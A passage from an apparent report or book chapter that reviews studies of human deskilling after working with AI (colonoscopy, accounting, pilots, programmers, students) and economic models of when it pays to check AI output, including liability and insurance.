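A manager would have trouble predicting this from the reviewers' reports. The reviewers flagged 400 errors a month before the system improved and 40 a month afterward. The better system accounts for a factor of five in that tenfold fall and weaker checking for a factor of two, but the count of flagged errors doesn't separate the two. If the manager credits the whole fall to the system, she will believe its error rate is 0.5%, half the true rate, and she may decide she needs fewer reviewers.

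## Do skills fade when a machine does the work?

The relaxed reviewers in the last example could have caught more errors by looking harder, but that does not help someone who has lost the skill or never learned it. To test for this, researchers have to take the machine away. They can then compare how well a person works without it with how well she did earlier, or with how well similar people who never had the machine do. The results are mixed for experienced people and somewhat clearer for learners.

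### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. In a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials, it raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points.

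*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that installed such software in late 2021. The doctors then worked with it on some days and without it on others. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Allowing for chance, the true fall could be between about 2 and 10 percentage points. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

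A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed at the same time. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, so the clinics could take more patients off their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, nearly twice as many as in the first. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload might explain the decline (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025).

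Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, and more of them were men. Younger people have fewer adenomas, while men have more than women. But age cannot explain much of the fall. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to drop by nearly 30 points to lower the overall rate by six points. The decline also remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. However, they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, so they could not fully adjust for differences in risk.

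Much of the fall came from the five women among the doctors, whose detection rate went from 37.5% to 22.4%. The fourteen men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. Rates also fell furthest at the clinics where they started highest. This could be regression to the mean, in which people who have had an unusually good few months tend to do less well in the next few, whatever else happens. Or perhaps the doctors who were best at detection had the most skill to lose. Three months of data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

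Doctors also did no better with the software switched on than they had before it arrived. Once they had it, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when they used it and 22.4% when they didn't, compared with 28.4% before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because using it on some days makes doctors worse on the others, and the trials then compare AI with this weakened performance. But the same pattern would appear if the patients who came after the software arrived had fewer adenomas.

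Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost a skill. They still did nearly half their colonoscopies without AI in the second period, and people with decades of experience probably wouldn't forget how to recognise an adenoma in three months while practising that often. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when the software was off. If so, their attention declined rather than their skill, but nobody tested whether a warning would have restored their performance.

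In a letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest a less worrying explanation, "skill reallocation". Doctors who rely on software to spot growths may practise spotting less and concentrate on other things, such as checking that the camera sees the whole bowel wall. Consistent with this, doctors found advanced adenomas, the growths most likely to become cancer, about as often as before (0.063 per colonoscopy, compared with 0.062). But these growths are rare, and the study did not record what the doctors paid attention to. In their reply, the Polish researchers called their work hypothesis-generating, meaning that it gives others an idea to test. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, classes the study's result as a "signal", which is weaker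 than a demonstrated effect.

### Attempts to find the same decline elsewhere

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors for three years at a Japanese hospital that had installed detection software in half of its colonoscopy rooms. It compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved even in the rooms without AI. Those who had started lower did not change much without it, and neither group got worse.

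This is reassuring about years of exposure to AI, but doctors also learn from three years of ordinary work, and that learning could hide a small loss of skill caused by AI. The study also covered only one hospital and left out novices. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomed the results, notes that the research team included developers of the software. All the Polish doctors were highly experienced, but the editorial contrasts them with the Japanese doctors by saying that the decline in Poland was worst among the less experienced.

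A letter to the journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), reports that in the Japanese data, doctors working without AI found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. If so, the harm comes from using AI, and doctors perform better without it. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, so patients with more serious disease may have ended up in the rooms without AI despite the matching.

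Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, came closer to a direct test by taking the software away. Thirteen Norwegian doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) and judged it to be five millimetres or larger.

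| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors (over 1,000 colonoscopies each) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors (100 to 1,000 each) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. Afterwards their combined rate was still higher than at the start, but the three doctors who had started with the lowest rates did only 56 of the 476 colonoscopies in that phase. The difference almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each colonoscopy. The experienced doctors hardly changed at any stage. Of all thirteen doctors, some got better and about as many got worse.

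Pedersen and colleagues conclude that AI had no lasting effect on the doctors' skills, for better or worse. But the experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The numbers are also small enough that the study could have missed a real loss. Judging by the range of error around the result, the experienced doctors' true detection rate after AI could have been as low as about 23%, a drop not much smaller than the Polish one. The study also left out the smallest growths, which the Polish study counted.

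The Polish and Norwegian results can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues, including Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, suggest that working alongside AI may cause a decline that fades once the AI is gone. A temporary decline also fits the idea that the Polish doctors lost attention more than skill.

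### Accountants and pilots after years of reliance

Doctors who alternate between working with and without a machine get regular practice, but many people do not. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2023) describes an accounting firm whose staff had relied for years on software that kept track of clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, and calculated how much value they lost. When the firm stopped using the software, the accountants found they no longer understood work they were still responsible for. Neither they nor their managers had noticed the loss while the software was running.

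In this case, unlike the examples of Amazon and the Dutch tax authority, the software went away and people then struggled with the task. But the case covers only one firm, and the evidence comes from what people there told the researchers, not from tests before and after. Staff who joined after the software arrived may never have learned the work, and a case study cannot easily distinguish them from colleagues who forgot it. The case shows that an organisation can lose a skill without noticing, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

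*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they said they rarely practised. They had much more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next on the route and recognising instrument failures.

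Bainbridge expected operators' physical control skills to fade without use, but these pilots flew by hand better than her argument suggests. The mental tasks they did badly on matter more for checking a machine. A pilot who can't tell that an instrument has failed, or where the aircraft should be by now, can't tell that the autopilot is following bad information. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying also did worse on these tasks. Perhaps following the flight mentally keeps the skill alive, or perhaps pilots who are weaker at the mental work drift off more easily. The study had no record of the same pilots' performance years earlier, so it cannot prove that they had got worse.

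### Programmers learning something new

The evidence on learners is stronger because researchers can randomly assign people to learn with or without AI, so the two groups should otherwise differ only by chance. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks using Trio, a code library for writing programs that do several things at once. Most had programmed for at least seven years, but they had not used Trio. Half could consult an AI assistant that could write a complete and correct solution, and the others worked from the same written instructions without it.

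Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The programmers who had used the assistant scored 50% on average, and the others scored 67%. The assistant did not save a statistically significant amount of time, partly because some people spent much of the session writing questions to it. Shen and Tamkin attribute the higher scores to the errors that programmers without the assistant ran into and had to fix themselves.

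The quiz is unusually relevant to checking because it asked people to find faults in code, work out what a piece of code does and explain the ideas behind the library, but not to write code. Someone reviewing a program written by AI needs these skills, and the people who used AI learned them less well. Their years of professional experience did not protect them from failing to learn something new.

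Some people learned well even with the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the users into six patterns of behaviour. In three of the patterns, people asked the AI to explain things, asked only about concepts, or got code from it and then made sure they understood it. The average scores for these patterns were between 65% and 86%. In the other three, people left most of the thinking to the AI, and the averages were between 24% and 39%. But each pattern included only a handful of people, and because they chose how to use the AI, the ones who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn in the first place.

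Nobody in the study knew the library at the start, so the experiment shows a failure to learn over about half an hour, not a loss of existing skill. It did not test whether the programmers in the AI group would have caught up after a few more days of using the library at work.

### Fractions after ten minutes with a chatbot

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, everyone did 12 fraction problems, and some people had an AI assistant that already had the answers and would give the solution if they typed "answer?". The assistant was then removed without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The assistant group solved 57% of these, compared with 73% for people who had worked alone throughout. The assistant group also skipped problems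 more often (20% against 11%), although there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

The 16-point gap is probably larger than the effect of AI. The researchers had decided to drop anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, so that people who could not do fractions at all would not blur the results. But someone with the assistant could pass this test without being able to do fractions, so the researchers dropped 41 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 who had AI. The AI group therefore kept more people who were weak at fractions, and would have done worse on the final problems even if AI had no effect.

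Liu and colleagues pointed out this flaw and fixed it in the second experiment, which had 667 people. They gave everyone three easy problems before the assistant appeared and used the results to decide whom to drop, which removed similar shares of the two groups (about 12% and 13%). People who had been given the assistant solved 71% of the final problems, against 77% for the others. They skipped 10% of the problems, against 7%, a smaller gap than before that could be chance. The better experiment still found harm, but less than half as much as the first.

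The AI group's averages include people who used the assistant in different ways. After the second experiment, the researchers asked them how they had used it.

| Group in the second experiment | People | Final problems solved without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Had AI, mostly asked it for answers | 189 | 65% |
| Had AI, asked for hints or clarifications | 82 | 76% |
| Had AI, said they did not use it | 37 | 89% |
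| Never had AI | 277 | 77% |

It may well be true that asking for answers does harm and asking for hints does not, as the table suggests, but the groups may also have differed from the start. People who had the assistant and ignored it (third row) worked without help, just like the people in the last row, yet they did 12 points better. Ignoring an assistant is unlikely to make anyone better at fractions, so they were probably more able or more determined, even though the groups had done about equally well on the easy problems at the start. Likewise, the people who asked for answers may have been less determined than average, in which case some of their poor result would have happened anyway.

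Ten minutes is too short for these people to have forgotten fractions. But the people without AI had just practised on a string of problems, and most of those with AI had practised much less. Liu and colleagues think that AI also makes people expect an immediate answer, so they give up sooner when they don't get one. The higher skip rate in the first experiment supports this, but the second experiment supports it only weakly. People were also paid the same however many problems they solved, so those who had grown used to help had little reason to make an effort once it was gone. The third experiment replaced fractions with reading comprehension, and the paper reports similar results.

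### A chatbot in the classroom

School students have more reason to learn arithmetic than people who do it for a few dollars, because the students will face an exam. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey, during their mathematics lessons. One group practised with an ordinary chatbot, another with a version that avoided giving the answer and offered hints that teachers had helped to design, and a third with only their books and notes.

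Students did much better in practice with either chatbot. On a later exam without any help, those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without one. Those who had used the guided tutor scored about the same as the group without a chatbot.

Because the researchers chose who got which chatbot, differences in students' motivation cannot explain the gap between the two versions. The experiment is therefore better evidence for giving people hints from AI instead of answers than the tables of behaviour patterns are. The guided tutor avoided the harm but did not improve exam results, even though its users had done far better during practice. A teacher who judged either chatbot by students' practice work would have thought it was a success.

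Earlier experiments with adults found something similar. Shen and Tamkin cite one in which AI helped people write better Facebook posts and performance reviews, but they wrote no better afterwards without it. In another, consultants without technical training could do data analysis with AI but not without it afterwards. The paper on that experiment called the AI an "exoskeleton". Neither result is deskilling, since people ended up roughly where they began. But a manager who saw only the assisted work would think the staff had learned something.

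### Cases in which people kept the benefit

Working with a machine sometimes makes people better at the job even without it. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-service workers, many of whom had an AI program that suggested replies as they chatted with customers. Workers with the program resolved about 15% more problems per hour, and newer workers gained the most. When the program broke down, workers still did better than they had before they got it, and the gain was larger for those who had used it longer and followed its suggestions more closely.

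The program was trained on the conversations of the most successful workers, so its suggestions showed beginners how good colleagues would answer. A worker could read a suggestion, send it and see at once whether the customer was satisfied. Someone who copies the answer to a fraction problem, by contrast, learns nothing about how to find it. But the breakdowns tested only how quickly workers could answer customers, not whether they could notice when the program suggested something false.

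Three Polish doctors who had trained with AI also did better than might be expected when they worked without it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared them with three colleagues who had trained in the usual way. After training, all six did their first 1,000 colonoscopies without AI. The doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also spent about a minute longer examining the bowel, perhaps because constant alerts during training had taught them to look carefully.

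The comparison covers 6,000 patients but only six doctors. If one of the three trained with AI was gifted, her thousand patients would raise the group's average, and adding more patients wouldn't correct for it. The researchers also didn't assign the trainees at random. Still, the result is the opposite of what we would expect if AI simply kept trainees from learning. The supervised trainees had to steer the camera, inspect each spot the software marked and decide what it was, so they kept practising. They also learned from the pathologist's report on each growth whether they had been right.

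Professional Go players offer evidence over a longer period. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) used a strong AI program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. Their moves improved noticeably after 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players, and they also tried more new moves. Unlike most office workers, these players regularly have their unassisted skill tested, because they study with AI but play official games without it. They lose if they have only copied what a machine recommended.

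People usually answer worries about lost skills by pointing to calculators. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Calculators* (Ellington, 2003) combined 54 studies of school students and found that using calculators in class did not hinder the development of mathematical skills. Students who had used calculators did better on tests that allowed them, but results were mixed on tests that did not. An earlier review by Hembree and Dessart (1986) found one exception in the fourth grade, at about age nine, when regular calculator use seemed to hold back the basic skills of average students.

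The calculator studies are reassuring for schools that also teach arithmetic by hand, as most of the schools studied did. They do not show what would happen if children never learned it, as in Asimov's story. A calculator also leaves the student to decide which calculation to do, whereas a chatbot can read the question, choose the method and write out the answer, leaving the student much less to practise.

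### Does the skill come back?

The strongest experiments are also the shortest. Shen and Tamkin's programmers had access to AI for about half an hour, Liu's participants for about ten minutes, and both groups were tested immediately afterwards. These studies can show that AI caused a difference, but not that the difference lasts until the next day. Someone who skipped the practice of solving a dozen fraction problems by asking for the answers could probably make it up that evening. The harm would grow only if she kept asking for answers for months, and a ten-minute experiment cannot show whether it would then grow steadily or level off.

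Most studies of people who used automation for months or years did not assign them at random, and the results conflict. The accountants and pilots had trouble with mental work that the machine had done for them. The doctors in Japan and Norway showed no clear loss, but they had continued to do colonoscopies themselves, and the AI only marked spots on a screen. The accountants' software kept the accounts for them, so they did none of that work until it stopped. That difference may matter more than how long people used the machine.

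The Norwegian study gives the only hint of how fast a lost skill might return. The experienced doctors did their colonoscopies without AI an average of about four months after those with AI, and by then their results were close to where they had started. If AI had weakened their skills, they had mostly recovered within a few months of ordinary work. But the study included no unaided colonoscopies during the months with AI, so nobody measured whether their skills had declined. The Polish study found a decline but ended before anyone could see a recovery. A trial that followed the same doctors through both the months with AI and the months after could answer the question, and Budzyń and colleagues have called for randomised trials in which doctors switch between the two ways of working.

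If Greengrass is right about relearning, the accountants who had done the work by hand before the software arrived should have recovered faster than newer staff. To estimate how long it would take to recover from losing its software, a firm therefore needs to know how many of its staff have done the work by hand.

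## When does it pay to check a machine's work?

Keeping staff in practice costs a firm money, and so does every check they make. If the software never failed, that money would be wasted. Three models published in 2026 compare the cost of checking with the errors it prevents. They differ on who loses when people decide that checking isn't worth the effort.

### A worker who decides how hard to check

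*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) describes a worker who can do a task herself or give it to an AI system and choose how carefully to check the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the task by hand. She knows how reliable the AI is and has no psychological biases. Her employer wants the same result but has more at stake and bears only part of the burden of her effort.

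In the paper's default figures, success is worth 8 points to the worker and failure costs her 6. The employer gains 14 points or loses 12, and also bears 30% of the cost of her effort. She gets the task right 75% of the time, and the AI gets it right 65% of the time. Suppose that doing the task by hand costs her 3 points of effort, while the most thorough check costs 1. Her catch rate *c* depends on her effort *s* and her checking ability *a*, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

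*c* = 1 − 1/(1 + 2*as*).

If the AI's error rate is *e*, checking gains her

*e* × *c* × 7.5 − *s*.

She gains 7.5 points on average from each error she catches, because redoing the task takes 3 points and gives her a 75% chance of turning a failure into a success, which is worth 14. The first bit of effort raises her catch rate most, so if that isn't worthwhile, more effort won't be either. Checking is worthwhile only if 15 × *e* × *a* is greater than 1, where *e* is the AI's error rate and *a* is her ability. If the AI is wrong 35% of the time, she starts to check only if her ability is above 0.19.

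| Worker | Tasks done correctly | Worker gets | Employer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works by hand | 75% | 1.5 | 6.6 |
| Poor checker (ability 0.15), delegates without checking | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Good checker (ability 1), delegates and catches 56% of errors | 80% | 3.9 | 8.4 |
| Good checker with a 95% reliable AI, delegates without checking | 95% | 7.3 | 12.7 |

The poor checker doesn't check because she would lose more than she gained by it, not because she is lazy or overconfident. Delegating the task saves her 3 points of effort and leaves her 1.6 points better off overall, while her employer loses 1.7. The employer does better with the AI than without it only if her ability is above about 0.37. Between 0.19 and 0.37 she does check, but not well enough to make up for the AI's extra errors.

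The last row supports the argument in psychology that people should check machines less often when they seldom fail. Once the AI is right 95% of the time, no worker on the ability scale gains by checking, and the employer still gets far more than before. If the worker checked as much as the employer would like, the employer would get 13.0, only 0.3 more than it does now.

But a slightly better AI can leave the employer worse off. For example, a fast worker might lose only 1 point by doing the task by hand and have a checking ability of 0.1. When the AI succeeds 65% of the time, she prefers to do the work herself, and her employer gets 7.2. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, she hands over everything and checks nothing, and her employer gets 6.2. If she wrongly believes the rate has risen, she does the same, and her employer gets 4.9.

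These changes are sudden because her payoff changes in proportion to the share of the work she delegates, so she delegates all of it or none. With the original AI, a fast worker with an ability of 0.35 does every task by hand. At 0.36 she gives every task to the AI and catches about a third of its errors, which leaves the employer slightly worse off. In one variant, Huang and colleagues assume that each extra bit of delegation lowers the worker's payoff by a little more than the last. Some workers then delegate part of the work, and delegation changes gradually with ability, but weak checkers still delegate when it leaves the employer worse off.

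The model doesn't account for people sometimes changing correct answers when they check them. This matters in the paper's one exercise with real data, on a clinician who read chest X-rays. Across 38 cases, the clinician got every finding right 44.7% of the time working alone and 39.5% with AI. The AI alone scored 36.8%. The researchers infer from these figures that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors and would do better without it. But they first removed the cases in which the clinician had overruled an AI that was right. The clinician also took longer with the AI than without it. The researchers attributed this partly to the time needed to use the interface, and subtracted that time. They present the exercise as an illustration of how to fit the model to data, not as a test of the model.

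An employer who can see how much workers check could pay them for it directly. In the model, a reward of 0.2 points per unit of effort lowers the ability at which a worker starts checking from 0.19 to 0.15. But the employer could not tell from approval rates alone who was checking carefully.

### Output gets cheaper faster than checking does

Huang and colleagues look at one worker and one task. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* asks what happens to a whole economy as AI improves, and gives each task two costs:

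cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × recorded knowledge)

cost to check = the expert's pay × time until the result is known / the expert's experience

The first cost falls whenever computing power or recorded knowledge grows. The second stays high where results are slow to appear, as with an investment in a new company. An experienced investor can judge sooner, but she is also paid more. If she is three times as experienced as a colleague and earns five times as much, a check by her costs about 1.7 times as much as one by him.

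The paper calls tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check the "runaway risk zone". Its prediction that this zone will grow depends partly on how it defines human checking. A check counts as human only while nobody can reduce it to a measurement. Once a program can do it, as when an automatic test shows whether code works, the paper counts it as ordinary machine work. The checking left to people is therefore always the part that is hard to measure. The paper does allow that checking can get cheaper, through better tools for seeing what an AI system has done and simulated practice for the people who check. Whether the zone grows depends on how fast those improve, which the paper does not measure.

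When a firm uses AI without checking it, some of the harm lands on other people. The paper calls such work a "Trojan Horse", because it looks like good output until the fault appears, and puts its amount at

harmful output = (1 − alignment) × (1 − share checked) × AI work.

Alignment here is a number between 0 and 1 for how closely the AI's work follows what people wanted. If AI does 1,000 units of work, people check 600 of them, and alignment is 0.9, the harmful output is 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 40 units. If AI work grows to 10,000 units and people can still check only 600, the harmful output rises to 940 units. The formula treats all checked work as harmless, so it leaves out the errors that reviewers miss.

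A firm accepts this risk when it expects to pay less for failures than for checks. One of the paper's examples is a program that passes every test but contains a security flaw that goes unnoticed until an attacker uses it. The firm gets its program on time, but its customers lose their data. The paper's historical examples fit less well. Zillow, an American property company, bought houses in 2021 at prices its software had set too high, but it owned the houses, so much of the loss was its own. The Texas power failure of the same year did hurt people who had no say in how the grid worked, but the paper attributes the failure to a market that did not pay for resilience, not to unchecked AI.

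### The junior posts that train future checkers

The cost of checking also depends on how many experienced people there are, and people gain experience mostly by doing the work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* writes this as

new expertise = *δ* × study^*γ* × (work + *σ* × simulated practice)^(1 − *γ*),

from which it subtracts the expertise that wears away over time. Here *δ* sets the overall speed of learning, *γ* says how much theory matters compared with practice, and *σ* says how close a simulation comes to real work. If *γ* is 0.3 and firms automate half of the work that juniors used to do, new expertise falls by 38%, even if the juniors study as much as before. If firms automate all of it and offer no simulated practice, new expertise falls to zero. With a simulator that is half as good as the real thing, a trainee would need two hours in it to replace one hour of work.

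Junior work used to pay for at least part of this training. A trainee who spent a year reviewing documents did work that a client would buy, and learned to recognize a bad contract. If AI reviews the documents for almost nothing, a firm that still wants trainees has to pay for their practice itself, and may then lose them to a rival that trained nobody. Each firm would rather hire people another firm has trained, but if they all rely on this, there will eventually be no trained people to hire.

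Trained experts may also help to replace themselves. Every time an expert corrects an AI system, she produces an example that the next version can learn from. The paper calls this the "codifier's curse". Experts as a group might do better to keep their knowledge to themselves, but if one refuses to sell it, another will probably accept the money.

There is some evidence that junior hiring has fallen. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* cites research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a decline in demand for entry-level workers in occupations exposed to AI. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen report that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. They did not find that AI was putting people out of work in general.

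This evidence covers only the first stage, where it matches the theory's prediction. A gap between groups of workers can have several causes, and firms may have cut junior posts because they expected AI to do the work, before it could. The figures count jobs and do not measure skill. If the theory is right, the shortage of people who can check AI's work will appear when today's missing juniors would have become senior, perhaps ten years from now. The juniors firms still hire may learn faster, as newer customer-service workers seemed to do when software suggested replies to them. A smaller intake could then still produce enough experts, but nobody has yet followed such a group long enough to know.

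### When good advice removes the reason to learn

People also learn from what others have worked out. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) argue that AI could destroy this shared knowledge even while giving everyone excellent advice.

A good decision needs two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge is the same for everyone, such as how a disease develops. Specific knowledge concerns one case, such as this patient's symptoms. When a doctor works hard to understand a patient, she mainly wants to treat that patient, but she also learns a little about the disease that other doctors can use. A programmer who tracks down a rare fault gets a working program, and if she posts the solution online, thousands of strangers can use it. Nobody pays either of them for this contribution, so they ignore it when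 deciding how hard to work.

In the model, an AI agent supplies specific knowledge. The doctor no longer needs to work so hard on each patient, and her patients do at least as well as before. But she and her colleagues now add less to general knowledge, which goes out of date as new diseases and treatments appear. If *X* is the precision of general knowledge, *E* is what the community's learning adds in one period and *D* is how fast the world changes, then

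1/*X*(next period) = 1/(*X* + *E*) + *D*.

Suppose *D* is 0.1. If the community adds 5 in each period, *X* stays at 5. If AI advice cuts the addition to 2, *X* falls and settles at about 3.6. Less learning alone therefore reduces people's knowledge but does not wipe it out. A collapse needs a second effect. Specific knowledge is worth less to a doctor who understands little about disease, so as *X* falls she has less reason to study her patients closely, and her reduced effort lowers *X* again.

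Whether this spiral can take hold depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. The threshold is an elasticity of effort of 4, meaning that a 1% fall in the reward for effort cuts effort by about 4%. If people respond less strongly, general knowledge shrinks as AI improves but does not collapse at any given level of accuracy. If they respond more strongly, general knowledge can either last or collapse, and it collapses in a community that starts with too little. More accurate AI raises the amount a community needs to start with, and past a certain accuracy, knowledge collapses however much there was at the start.

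People's welfare therefore rises with the accuracy of the advice up to a point and then falls, even when people respond too weakly to cause a collapse. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could cap accuracy at that point by adding random noise to the AI's personal advice. If general knowledge had already run low, the regulator would first ban such advice for a time, so that people had to learn for themselves again. The ban would fail if knowledge had fallen too far to recover without AI.

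A cap would be hard to set. When a very large community shares what it learns, the best accuracy under the formulas is more than 80% of the level that causes a collapse, so a regulator would have to aim quite close to that level without knowing exactly where it was. The noise would also give some patients worse treatment today to benefit future patients, and people could avoid it by using an uncapped system from another country. Better sharing of what people learn has no such drawback, and in the model it always raises welfare and makes a collapse less likely.

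### Testing the assumptions

The authors describe their analysis as purely theoretical, and they do not estimate the elasticity on which a collapse depends. They do cite evidence for the first step, in which people stop contributing to shared knowledge. Activity has fallen on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, as people have taken their questions to chatbots. Wikipedia shows a similar pattern on subjects that ChatGPT handles well. This evidence does not show that programmers as a group now know less, or that knowing less leads them to make less effort, which is the step that turns a decline into a collapse.

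The model also assumes that specific advice is worthless to someone without general knowledge, and that the AI agent offers no general knowledge. The first assumption may hold for a doctor choosing a treatment, but it is less true of a patient who takes the right pill or a driver who follows correct directions through an unfamiliar city. If the AI holds the general knowledge and acts on it, people can know very little and still get good results, as long as the AI's knowledge stays up to date. In one extension, AI produces some general knowledge without human effort, as it can in games and formal proofs, where a program can confirm the answer. General knowledge then never falls to zero, though better personal advice still lowers it.

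In the blog essay *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that everyone in the model is alike and works for a single period, with no overlapping generations and nobody whose main job is to look after what others have learned. Real communities have older experts who teach and correct mistakes because they care about their successors or their reputation, and AI advice would not remove those reasons. Robbins compares these experts to grandmothers, who in human evolution helped feed and raise children after they could no longer have their own. Even a few such people would add to general knowledge in every period, so it could never reach zero.

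The objection is mathematically sound, and it has the same effect as the extension in which AI produces some knowledge itself. But it removes only the worst outcome. A few experts might keep general knowledge just above zero, which would do little for patients. And if hospitals stop training juniors to work without AI, they will run out of these experts a generation later. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2025 model by Enrique Ide that does include novices and experts. In it, firms that automate entry-level tasks disrupt how unwritten knowledge is passed on, which can slow long-run growth.

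Huang and colleagues also treat people's abilities as fixed. In their model, the good checker stops checking once the AI is 95% reliable, and the employer loses hardly anything. If her ability then fades from lack of use, the employer will find out only when the AI gets worse and her checking is needed again. Nobody has yet modelled a worker who chooses how hard to check and whose skill depends on that choice.

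### Who pays when nobody checks

When the worker doesn't check the machine's work, the employer bears the loss. The employer sees at least some of the failures, so it can protect itself by training a poor checker or keeping her on manual work. When a firm deploys AI unchecked, the harm may fall on customers and other outsiders, who often don't know that nobody checked the AI's work. When people stop adding to shared knowledge or firms stop training juniors, the harm falls on people who will need that knowledge later, including some who are still at school.

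Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, can move the cost back to the firm. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the reviewers' catch rate, *H* the harm that an uncaught error does, *L* the share of that harm for which the firm ends up paying, and *k* the cost of one check. A firm that cares only about money will check if

*e* × *c* × *L* × *H* > *k*.

Suppose a firm uses AI to decide 10,000 insurance claims a month. The AI gets 1% of them wrong, reviewers catch 40% of the errors, each uncaught error costs a customer $2,500, and each check costs $5. Checking every claim costs $50,000 a month and prevents $100,000 of harm, so it is worth doing. But if the firm pays for only 30% of the harm, checking saves it only $30,000, and it will not check. Checking saves the firm money only if it pays for more than half of the harm.

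Firms often pay for only part of the harm they cause. Customers may never discover a mistake or be able to prove what caused it, and some harm appears only years later. A small company can also cause more damage than it can pay for.

Even full liability does not make checking worthwhile if the reviewers are bad at it. With a catch rate of 10%, checking in the example prevents only $25,000 of harm but still costs $50,000, so the firm would rather pay the claims. Full liability does give the firm a reason to want better reviewers, because raising the catch rate from 10% to 40% would be worth $75,000 a month. The same improvement would be worth only $22,500 to a firm that pays for 30% of the harm.

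Firms that pass liability down to the employee who signs, as they may be tempted to do, can still end up worse off than if she had done the work by hand. In Huang and colleagues' model, doubling the poor checker's penalty for failure from 6 points to 12 makes her check but doesn't improve her ability, so she catches only 11% of the errors. The employer then gets 5.5, more than 4.9 but still less than the 6.6 it got when she worked by hand.

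Insurance can weaken or strengthen the incentive to check that liability creates. If a firm pays a flat premium and the insurer pays every claim, the firm saves nothing by checking. An insurer can avoid this by leaving the firm to pay part of each loss, or by charging less to firms that can prove their reviewers catch errors. It could plant errors in a firm's work, count how many the reviewers find, and base the premium on the result. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that the ability to insure AI's results will become one of the main ways firms compete, and recommends that governments adopt liability rules that make firms bear the cost of rare disasters.

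Rare disasters are also the hardest to insure. Insurers can price ordinary mistakes because they happen often and mostly independently of one another. A new AI system has no record of losses, and if hundreds of firms use the same one, a bad update could make all of them claim at once. Insurers would have to charge a high premium or cap what they pay, and a cap would leave the largest losses with the firm, its customers or the state.

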